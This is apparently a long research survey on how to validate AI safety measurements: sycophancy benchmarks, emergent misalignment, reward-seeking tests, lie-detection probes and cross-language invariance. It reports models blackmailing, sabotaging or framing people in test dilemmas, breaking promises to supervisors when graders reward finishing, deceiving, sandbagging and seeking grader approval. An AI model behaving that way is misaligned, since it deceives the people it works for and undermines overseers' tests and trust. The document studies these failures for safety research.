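Warm training is therefore a rather imprecise way to validate a sycophancy test, because it raised sycophancy but also raised errors on questions where there was no opinion to agree with. The researchers also compared errors at only two points, before training and after the second pass. They had saved versions of the models at several other points, so plotting a dose-response curve for errors would not require any new training.

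### When narrow training spreads

Emergent misalignment is a more extreme case of training that changes several things at once. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on only insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), others have since produced the effect in several model families by training on data such as incorrect advice and, in some cases, even harmless data.

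Training a model to write insecure code can also change its score on a test of general harmfulness. Before 2025, a researcher could reasonably have predicted no change and blamed the test when the score moved, but the evidence mostly suggests that the theory behind the prediction was wrong. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites work in which harmless versions of the training datasets did not produce comparable misalignment, so extra training alone isn't the cause. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that the effect depends partly on weights shared between subjects. Removing the weights identified from one kind of harmful training often reduced the misalignment that a different kind produced, while removing random weights did not. If this is right, the measures of insecure code and general harmfulness moved together because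 they share a cause.

The metric still has limitations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that the results depend on the choice of judge and the scoring thresholds, and that a model that has only become less capable can be hard to tell from a misaligned one. It also compares retrained models that have the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions but different profiles of misbehaviour, so the rate alone can't distinguish them.

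Studies of emergent misalignment show how easily a researcher could choose the wrong doses of bad training data. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in which between 10% and 90% were wrong. In finance, health and law, noticeable misalignment appeared only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong. Wrong code had no such effect at any dose, perhaps because it was obviously wrong, whereas insecure code can look fine. In one place the paper calls the effect of small amounts of bad data insignificant, but in another it reports a tenfold increase in dangerous output, so the 75% threshold is tentative. If it is right, a researcher who used doses of 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% would see noticeable misalignment only at 100%.

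The effect of training on a metric depends on the test prompts as well as the amount of harmful data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. Mixing in harmless recipes could suppress misalignment on ordinary questions. But misalignment appeared when the questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and it increased with the share of harmful data. A test of only ordinary questions could therefore fail to detect the change in the model.

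### Opposed conditions

Training two copies of a model in opposite directions and subtracting one score from the other cancels out any side effect that both copies share. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used this method to measure sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge that scored replies against a written rubric. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one rubric rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. They then measured how often each copy failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

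The gap between the two kinds of copy grew steadily:

| Training steps | Gap in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

This is nearly linear, at roughly a quarter of a point per 100 steps. Ordinary drift during training can't easily explain it, because both copies trained for the same number of steps. At the end, the gap was positive for all 20 values. The average was 39.9% for copies trained to emphasize a value, 37.9% with a neutral rubric, and 36.9% for copies trained to suppress a value, so the measure moved in both directions.

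Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked these 20 values because judges applying them tended to favour sycophantic replies. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions, as one would expect if the measure responds to agreement and not just to any change of rubric. However, the effect is small, and both scores reported for this experiment come from one grader. Running a second sycophancy test on the same 40 copies would take little work and would be quite a strict check of convergence.

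*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses opposed conditions to build a measure of reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking normally can't be seen in behaviour, because a model that seeks the grader's approval and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

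The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise.

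Højmark and colleagues ran this on two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The earlier checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the later checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

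Both copies of the earlier checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the checkpoint did before it saw any documents. The researchers suspect that documents about honesty made honesty more salient, regardless of who the documents said wanted it. This unwanted side effect would have made a comparison with the untreated model misleading, but the subtraction should remove most of the effect.

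In the same study, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), so that they knew what a valid measure should find. Their first version of the measure gave a model documents about one party's wishes at a time. It failed because the model's behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' written reasoning suggested that they were inferring one party's wishes from another's. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. The researchers repaired the measure by using documents in which two parties' wishes conflicted, which removed this ambiguity.

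The new version identified the right party in nearly all the comparisons, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model's training rather than to the measure, and they have some independent support for that explanation. Separate checks showed that this model had learned its role least well, and its scores had moved towards users compared with the original model's.

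The study also tests a discriminant prediction. If later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, gaps between any two parties should have grown during the run. On neutral matters such as quotation marks in code, gaps involving the grader grew, while those among users, leadership and EU law stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

### Sycophancy through the stages of training

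Developers also run an uncontrolled version of these experiments whenever they train a model in stages. Many researchers think preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, which implies that sycophancy scores should rise at that stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Chao Péter Yang and colleagues tested this on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. They used SycEval to measure how often a model drops a correct answer after a rebuttal, a second benchmark to measure agreement with the user's opinions, and ELEPHANT to measure social sycophancy.

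Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Three of those four were for one model, OLMo 3. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of about 0.3 points. The models were already about as sycophantic at the end of supervised fine-tuning as the finished versions were.

This is evidence against the broad form of the common theory, but there are several reasons not to reject the theory entirely. Much of the fine-tuning data came from other models that had already had preference training, so preferences may have had an earlier, indirect effect. The models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also found, by analyzing the models' activations, that the preferred answers in the training data expressed sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones in all three cases.

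How strongly people prefer agreement also varies a lot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred answers with rejected ones in three collections of human ratings. The preferred answer was more often the more validating of the two than the less validating, but the margin ranged from 10.6 points in one collection to 1.5 in another. A network should therefore predict that sycophancy increases with training on the preferences of raters who like agreement, not with preference training in general.

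The table below shows how much each score changed from the base model, which has only learned to continue text, to the finished model. It also splits SycEval into its two sets of questions.

| Score (%) | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 65.9 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 45.7 |
| SycEval, maths only | 65.6 → 25.2 | 76.8 → 60.6 | 54.6 → 24.6 |
| SycEval, medicine only | 66.1 → 80.2 | 84.1 → 81.6 | 61.2 → 71.9 |
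| Agreement with opinions | 71.4 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | 41.2 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

In all three models, the SycEval score fell while the other two scores rose. If the three benchmarks measured the same tendency, this would be a clear failure of convergence.

The base models' scores are hard to trust, though. A base model can't take part in a chat, so Yang and colleagues gave it plain transcripts to continue. In half of the SycEval rebuttals, the transcript ended with the words "Revised Answer:", which strongly suggests that the answer should change and may have inflated the starting score. On ELEPHANT, only 15% to 48% of the base models' answers were coherent and relevant, and the scores in the table use only those. A base model that continues a request for advice may also be imitating the people who answer such requests online, who are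 often blunt, in which case its low score would reflect how those people write.

The prompts can't explain all of the disagreement, because SycEval used the same format for maths and medicine and the results still differed. Dropped answers fell sharply on the maths questions in two models and moderately in the third. On the medical questions, they rose in two models and barely changed in the third. Later training may have made the models better at maths, so they could check the user's claim and see that it was wrong. That would fit the prediction that models cave less when they are sure of an answer. Grading may also play a part, since it's easier to tell whether a number has changed than whether a paragraph of medical advice has become incorrect.

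Comparing scores only from the end of supervised fine-tuning onward is a fairer test of convergence, because by then all the models could take part in a chat. Between that point and the finished model, all three scores fell for SmolLM3 (one of them by only 0.1 points) and all three rose for OLMo 3. For Tülu 3, two fell and one rose. If each score moved up or down at random, all three would move in the same direction for at least two of the three models about 16% of the time. So the later stages provide a little evidence that the benchmarks measure something in common, and the comparison with base models provides less evidence against this than the table suggests.

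### Training on the test

Anthropic has trained a model on data that closely resembled one of its own tests. The test puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of cases.

Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered its rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. When the replies also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of failures.

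The researchers then tried data that looked quite different, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on about one twenty-eighth as much of this data matched the best result on the test, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the audit. So two models could score almost the same on the test but behave differently elsewhere. Cronbach and Meehl's distinction between coaching that improves thinking and coaching that improves only test-taking applies here too.

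Kutasov and colleagues call training on such dilemmas risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Anthropic trained two released models this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

The conclusion depends on the audit being a better guide than the test, which is plausible because the audit is broader. But the audit isn't a criterion either. In a later article on automated alignment research, Anthropic describes audits of this type as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

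### How optimization breaks a link

Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. Donald Campbell, who devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Fiske, made a similar point about social statistics in the 1970s.

A simple model shows how it happens. Suppose a test score is the sum of two independent parts, the construct (*C*) and whatever is peculiar to the test (*S*), such as familiarity with its scenarios. The correlation between the score and the construct across models is then:

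*r* = √[*V*<sub>C</sub> / (*V*<sub>C</sub> + *V*<sub>S</sub>)]

Here *V*<sub>C</sub> and *V*<sub>S</sub> are the variances of the two parts. Before anybody trains on the test, models differ little in familiarity with it. If *V*<sub>C</sub> is 1 and *V*<sub>S</sub> is 0.25, the correlation is 0.89, and a validation study would rightly support using the test. Then some developers, but not all, train on similar scenarios. If *V*<sub>S</sub> rises to 3, the correlation falls to 0.50, even though the test hasn't changed. The original validation study was correct about the models it covered, but it is now out of date.

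A model can also break the link between its score and the trait being measured by learning what graders look for. The later o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An honesty test would give that copy a high score, but the score would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it believes the grader rewards something else. A network for honesty should therefore include the prediction that scores don't depend on the model's beliefs about the grader. This prediction becomes more important with every round of training against a grader.

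A metric can remain valid after a developer trains a model on it. If the training changes the construct, the score and the other measures should improve together, as they did with the advice data. Developers can check this by keeping some measures out of training and seeing whether they change by about as much as the theory predicts. When a developer reports that a sycophancy rate has halved after training on invented conversations, the change on a test much less like those conversations is more informative than the reported drop.

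Developers also optimize a metric when they use it to choose between models, even if they keep the test out of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets by their scores on the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios. The best-scoring dataset in such a comparison usually owes some of its lead to luck or to quirks of the test, so even the advice data is probably a little worse than its score suggests.

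## Internal probes and observed behaviour

Training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve a model's score without changing much else. A measure that doesn't depend on how the model words its answers would be a useful check. Researchers can build one from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

### How a probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it. The weights can be the difference in mean activations between examples with and without a behaviour, as in Vennemeyer and colleagues' work on praise and agreement. They can also be fitted by logistic regression to best predict whether an example shows the behaviour.

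Suppose a model has only two activations, whereas real models have thousands. Across three lies, the activations are (4, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 3), with a mean of (3, 2). Across three honest replies, they are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), with a mean of (1, 1). Subtracting the honest mean from the lying mean gives (2, 1), so a reply's score is twice the first activation plus the second. The lies score 9, 8 and 7, and the honest replies score 4, 3 and 2.

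Separating the training examples is weak evidence that a probe works, so the researcher tests it on new replies. Suppose three new lies score 9, 6 and 4, and three new honest replies score 5, 3 and 2. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply. The AUROC is the share of such pairs, here 0.89. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means that the probe tends to score honest replies above lies. To count lies, the researcher also needs a threshold score above which a reply is classed as a lie, and a probe that ranks replies well can still have a bad threshold.

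A probe is an attractive second method for a multitrait-multimethod matrix because it doesn't depend on a behavioural test's answer format or judge. But if an LLM judge labels the probe's training examples, the probe can learn the judge's mistakes, and some of its agreement with the behavioural test will come from the shared labels. Researchers can instead tell the model to lie or be honest and use the instruction as the label, though the probe may then learn to detect the instruction.

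If a probe measures honesty, a network should predict that:

- it separates lies from honest replies even for kinds of lie that were not in its training data
- its scores don't depend on the topic, the emotional tone or whether a statement is true
- steering along its direction makes the model more or less honest

If the steering prediction fails, this damages the probe's standing as a measure less than the failure of any other prediction would, because a probe can detect a property without being able to cause it.

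### A feature that coincides with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that a probe can appear to detect truth but fail on a slightly different test. They trained probes on LLaMA 30b's activations for true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities. The probes were about 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject left out of the training, but about 41% accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing.

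A probe unaffected by the negation would have scored about 17%, so the negation must have affected these probes' outputs to some extent. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%, depending on the layer.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that coincides with truth in the training statements. For example, a feature that tracks whether words often occur together could be high for both "The earth orbits the sun" and its denial. More varied training data can remove this coincidence, but researchers can't be sure they have thought of all the others.

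### Deception probes on new kinds of lie

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried to detect the intention to deceive instead. They told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, then inserted the same true fact as its reply each time. They left out the activations for the end of each sentence, so the part they used could still have become a truth or a lie. The probe therefore learned from the difference between the instructions, and its training data contained no actual lies.

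The researchers tested the probe on replies that the model wrote itself. In one setting, the model acts as a trading assistant that has used inside information and has to report to its manager. Others involve role-play and deliberately doing badly on a test. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across four datasets. It transferred impressively from such artificial training data, but GPT-4o supplied most of the labels, the researchers left out ambiguous replies, and one dataset had only 24 honest replies.

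The probe also partly tracked the topic. Honest replies in these scenarios scored much higher than replies to ordinary requests. In one role-play, an employee admitted overstating their part in a project, and the confession scored higher than nearly all the ordinary replies. A researcher who set the threshold on ordinary chat would count many of these honest replies as lies.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code didn't set the probe's threshold as the accompanying paper described. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of role-play lies, down from 96%.

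Later studies found much weaker transfer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and ten datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statement, then tested them on sycophantic lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used small neural networks as probes and trained them on models that had been told to deceive. Its data came from Liars' Bench, a collection of labelled lies and honest replies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, which tests whether weak transfer is limited to probes.

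| Study | AUROC on the kind of data used in training | AUROC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | At least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, with a separate probe for each | 0.69 on average, with one general probe |
| Ying and colleagues | Above 0.95 | About 0.55 on sycophantic lies |
| Goyal and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.67 on average |
| Hopkins and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.75 |

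The activations evidently contain information that distinguishes each kind of lie from honest replies, but a direction that works for one kind often fails on another. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 71% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer and the training facts each explained less than 3%. On one set of MASK examples, the general probe had an AUROC of 0.37, so it usually ranked lies below honest replies. Instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised this to 0.70, but the researchers chose the best of 23 pairs after seeing the results, so the improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated.

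Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their kinds of data, and it worked well on each of them. A common direction therefore exists, though training a probe on one kind of data may not find it. Steering along this general direction made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made it better. The general direction may be useful for measurement without being part of what makes the model truthful.

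Near-perfect scores can also come from surface features. Goyal and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model, using only the words of the question and reply and no activations. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about different subjects in a small Qwen model, but acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template that the lies shared. This would be method variance, which can't be detected by changing only the subject of the lies.

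Most of these lies came from prompts. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's sex, and to deny it when asked. They tested the kind of probe Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, measuring its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest replies it passes. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models, barely above chance. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe could still rank lies above honest replies moderately well, but the threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them well.

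Training wasn't the only cause, because this probe also did badly when a prompt told an untrained model to keep the secret about the user's sex. Another probe, trained on the model's answers to "did you lie?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted secret but a median of 0.65 on the trained models, so training is the more likely explanation for its lower accuracy there.

### Harmfulness and refusal

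In most data, models refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, so a probe trained on such data could be tracking either harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by including harmful requests that models had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused.

Researchers compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations just before the reply, after the markers that the chat format adds. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted tended to resemble those for other harmful requests, and activations for harmless requests that it refused tended to resemble those for other harmless requests. Just before the reply, activations grouped by whether the model refused. Harmless requests that models refuse often contain dangerous-sounding words, so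 the grouping at the end of the request probably reflects more than vocabulary.

In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is weaker evidence, because Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well their probes transferred, compared with 98% for a version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot.

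Steering provides better evidence. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues distinguished the two by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal result is weak evidence on its own, because "No" can also express refusal. But for a request to make a bomb, steering along the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of the change expected if the model perceived more harm.

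On LessWrong, a reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may just produce refusal phrases. If so, it would be a poor measure of refusal in models trained on safe completions, because these models can withhold dangerous details without using such phrases.

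The same post reports that harmfulness directions differed between risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent. This fits the view that harmfulness is the sum of several parts and that refusal is a cause some of them share. The two directions may not stay separate in every future model, because *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that deliberately couples them.

### Persona vectors

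Persona vectors apply the difference in means to character traits. Chen and colleagues' method needs only a plain-language description of a trait to automatically collect activations with and without it (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Researchers can use the resulting vector to monitor the trait or steer the model. Earlier work covered only a few traits, but *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) compiles an inventory of 53.

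A strong correlation between a vector's score and the trait can be misleading if it comes mostly from differences between system prompts. For example, a researcher might use prompts that range from forbidding flattery to demanding it, and the prompt might account for 70% of the variance in both the vector's score and a judge's rating of flattery. If the averages for each prompt agree perfectly, the overall correlation will be 0.70 even when scores and ratings are unrelated among replies to the same prompt. The correlation among replies to the same prompt is therefore a much stricter test. The judge should also use a different definition of flattery from the description used to produce the vector, because sharing it would make some agreement likely.

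The vector may also depend on the persona the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode a trait such as assertiveness differently under different personas, and that probes perform differently accordingly. A vector taken from the default assistant could therefore be least reliable in role-play, which many honesty tests use.

### When the probe and the behaviour disagree

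If a probe and a behavioural test give conflicting results for the same replies, one of them may be wrong, or they may measure different things. The table lists the main explanations and a further test for each.

| Disagreement | Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, no behaviour | Latent disposition | Increase the pressure | The behaviour appears sooner where the score was high |
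| High score, no behaviour | Suppressed act | Weaken the process that seems to block the behaviour | The behaviour appears without extra pressure |
| High score, no behaviour | False alarm | Score innocent replies on the same topic | They score just as high |
| Low score, behaviour present | Wrong direction | Train a new probe on the missed cases and test it in other settings | The new probe detects the behaviour |
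| Low score, behaviour present | Other mechanism | Remove the reason for the behaviour but keep its usual cue | The behaviour continues |
| Low score, behaviour present | Mislabelled behaviour | Repeat the questions and relabel the replies without seeing the scores | Many of the labels change |

The high score for the employee's confession was a false alarm, since honest replies in deception-related scenarios tended to score high. A harmfulness probe, however, can correctly give a high score to a harmful request that the model accepts, because recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps.

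Researchers can use "latent disposition" to excuse a failed prediction, so they should decide in advance how much pressure to apply to the model before accepting that the score was a false alarm.

The low scores for sycophantic lies may mean that the model was not lying, or that the probe used the wrong direction. Ying and colleagues gave the model a question and a user with relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, who proposed an answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a lie. But a model might reasonably trust an expert, in which case the low score was correct. Attributing the same answer to a user with no expertise would help to test this. A probe trained on these cases did detect them, which suggests that the original direction was wrong, although the new probe may have learned only to detect agreement with the user.

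Some false answers may not involve an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice, a behaviour that is probably a learned reflex. If the model still gave Alice a wrong answer after she had shown that she knew the right one, a reflex would be the more likely explanation, and a low score on a probe for deceptive intent would be correct.

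In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. A probe for falsehood should give these statements a low score. If human raters judged them deceptive, the disagreement would come from the difference between falsehood and deception, not from a fault in either measure.

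Labelling errors can make a good probe look poor. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, about 25% changed, partly because a hint from the user sometimes altered the tested model's answer at random. If the revisions were right and errors were equally common among replies labelled as lies and replies labelled as honest, even a perfect detector would have had an AUROC of only 0.75 against the original labels.

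Neither method can be a gold standard for the other, because behavioural labels contain errors and probes are trained on labels. Cooney and colleagues also point out that lie detection is circular. To show that a false reply is a lie, researchers must establish that the model believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore include only lies that some method can detect. Cooney and colleagues verified beliefs in their own trained models by reading the models' written reasoning, which partly explains why an LLM judge that read the same reasoning had the highest balanced accuracy (0.82).

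A probe could still become more trustworthy than the labels it was trained on, as thermometers became more trustworthy than judging temperature by touch. To do so, it would need to predict models' behaviour in new settings better than the behavioural tests do.

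## Whether a score means the same across languages and prompt formats

Developers often translate a safety test into other languages or turn its multiple-choice questions into open ones, and the scores usually change. The models may really behave differently in the new setting, or the test may relate to the construct differently. A test has measurement invariance if the same level of the construct gives the same expected score in every group or setting.

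### What has to stay the same

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use the standard equation for a test item:

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The loading is how many points the score rises when the construct rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected score when the construct is zero. In a harmfulness test, a harsh judge raises the intercept, while a judge that barely distinguishes mild from severe harm lowers the loading.

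Psychologists check for invariance at three levels, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which construct | Only the structure of the test |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | Correlations, and effects measured in points |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | Averages as well |

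Comparing correlations across languages requires only metric invariance. Claiming that a model is more harmful in Swahili than in English requires scalar invariance, because the claim compares averages. The correlation of 0.88 between accuracy and caving in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* also requires scalar invariance, because each of its six data points is the average for one language.

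### A judge that adds ten points

Suppose three models are exactly as harmful in Swahili as in English, but the judge scores every Swahili reply 10 points higher.

| | True harmfulness | English score | Swahili score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Model B | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Model C | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The average score is 30 in English and 40 in Swahili, but this gap doesn't reflect a real difference in harmfulness. The models rank the same in both languages, and the test's correlation with any other measure is also the same. But if a company refuses to release models that score above 35, Model B passes in English and fails in Swahili. If one team tests Model A in Swahili and another tests Model B in English, the two models look equally harmful.

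Real judges have similar biases. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight automatic judges the same prompts and replies in 23 languages, using professional translations. On a five-point quality scale, the average score varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew replies scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The judges tended to give higher scores in languages with less text online.

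Developers usually validate a judge by checking whether it picks the better of two replies, and these judges were often right more than 90% of the time. That check can't detect a bias that raises both replies' scores equally. When Zhou and colleagues applied one pass mark to all languages, the share of replies that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points. In the safety category, one judge passed 23% of English replies and 67% of Ukrainian ones.

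Rankings can also change between languages. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reports that changing the language reversed 10–14% of a judge's verdicts, enough to reorder models with similar scores.

### Single questions that shift

Translation can also change some questions more than others. A question shows differential item functioning if test-takers from different groups have different chances of giving a particular answer, even though they have the same level of the construct.

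Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether questions change in difficulty between languages, using two capability tests and about 100 open models on each. They used the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors to put each language on the same scale as English, then checked whether each remaining question had become harder or easier. On average, 48.3% of the maths questions and 31.8% of the general knowledge questions had shifted significantly. Across all the questions they checked, the average shift would change a model's chance of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points.

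The loadings, which measure how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, were even less stable. A question's loading in one language only weakly predicted its loading in another. Rankings of models were much more stable, presumably because many of the shifts cancel out in a total score. Harmfulness tests could be more or less stable than these.

Few studies of safety tests have enough models for this analysis. A question's difficulty, measured in log odds, is estimated most precisely when half the models pass it, and the standard error is then 2/√*n* for *n* models. Even then, a study of 25 models would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in difficulty only if the shift was at least about 1.6, enough to cut a model's chance of passing from 50% to 17%. A study of 100 models would have the same chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 31%. The shift must be larger still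 if the study tests hundreds of questions at once. By comparison, *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale* tested the invariance of a questionnaire on 456 people in Poland and 441 in the United States.

The method also misses bias that affects every question equally. If a judge adds 10 points to every Swahili reply, the anchor questions shift as much as the others, so no single question stands out.

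### Three causes of a difference between languages

Scores can differ across languages because the model behaves differently, the translation changed the prompts, or the judge treats the languages differently. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

Suppose an LLM judge labels 20% of a model's English replies and 35% of its Swahili replies as harmful help. The researchers translate the Swahili replies into English and have the same judge regrade them. The rate falls to 28%, so the judge's treatment of Swahili accounts for 7 of the 15 points. They then ask Swahili speakers to rewrite any prompts that the translation distorted, and repeat the test. The rate falls to 25%, so the prompts account for another 3 points. The remaining 5 points are the best estimate of a real difference in behaviour, though errors in translating the replies could affect it.

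All three causes appear in a joint test by government institutes, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The institutes gave two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, harmful prompts in up to ten languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but privacy safeguards were weaker in English.

- **The judge:** it disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese replies and on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages. It often overlooked harmful details that followed an opening warning.
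- **The prompts:** the team that assessed the Cantonese replies did so under Canadian law, which made some of the prompts invalid as tests of malicious use.
- **The models:** Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

The last figure is less certain than it looks, because different people annotated different languages. If the Japanese annotators were stricter than the French ones, the human ratings would also lack invariance across languages.

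Refusals are particularly hard to compare across languages. The models tended to avoid direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where refusing directly would seem impolite. Counting refusal phrases would therefore underestimate how often the models declined in those languages.

Some bias tests stop working when they are translated. Abdullah X's test relied on surnames that signal high status in Chile. Most people in Kenya would not recognize them, so a faithful Swahili translation would no longer measure class bias there. Researchers would need to use local names, and they could then compare the direction of the bias between countries more safely than its size.

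### An audit of SycEval

Small changes to a prompt can change what a score means, even within a single language. In SycEval, Fanous and colleagues found more sycophancy when an objection came before the model had answered than when it came after (61.75% against 56.52% on maths questions), and they attributed the gap to timing.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out another difference between the two kinds of objection. At the two weakest of SycEval's four strengths, an objection after the answer only tells the model that it is wrong, while an objection before the answer also names an answer for it to accept. The auditors therefore added a condition in which the objection comes after the model's answer and names a different one. They measured the follow rate, which is how often the model's final answer matched the user's.

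| Model and question format | Effect of naming an answer (points) | Effect of objecting first, with naming held fixed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free text | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free text | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

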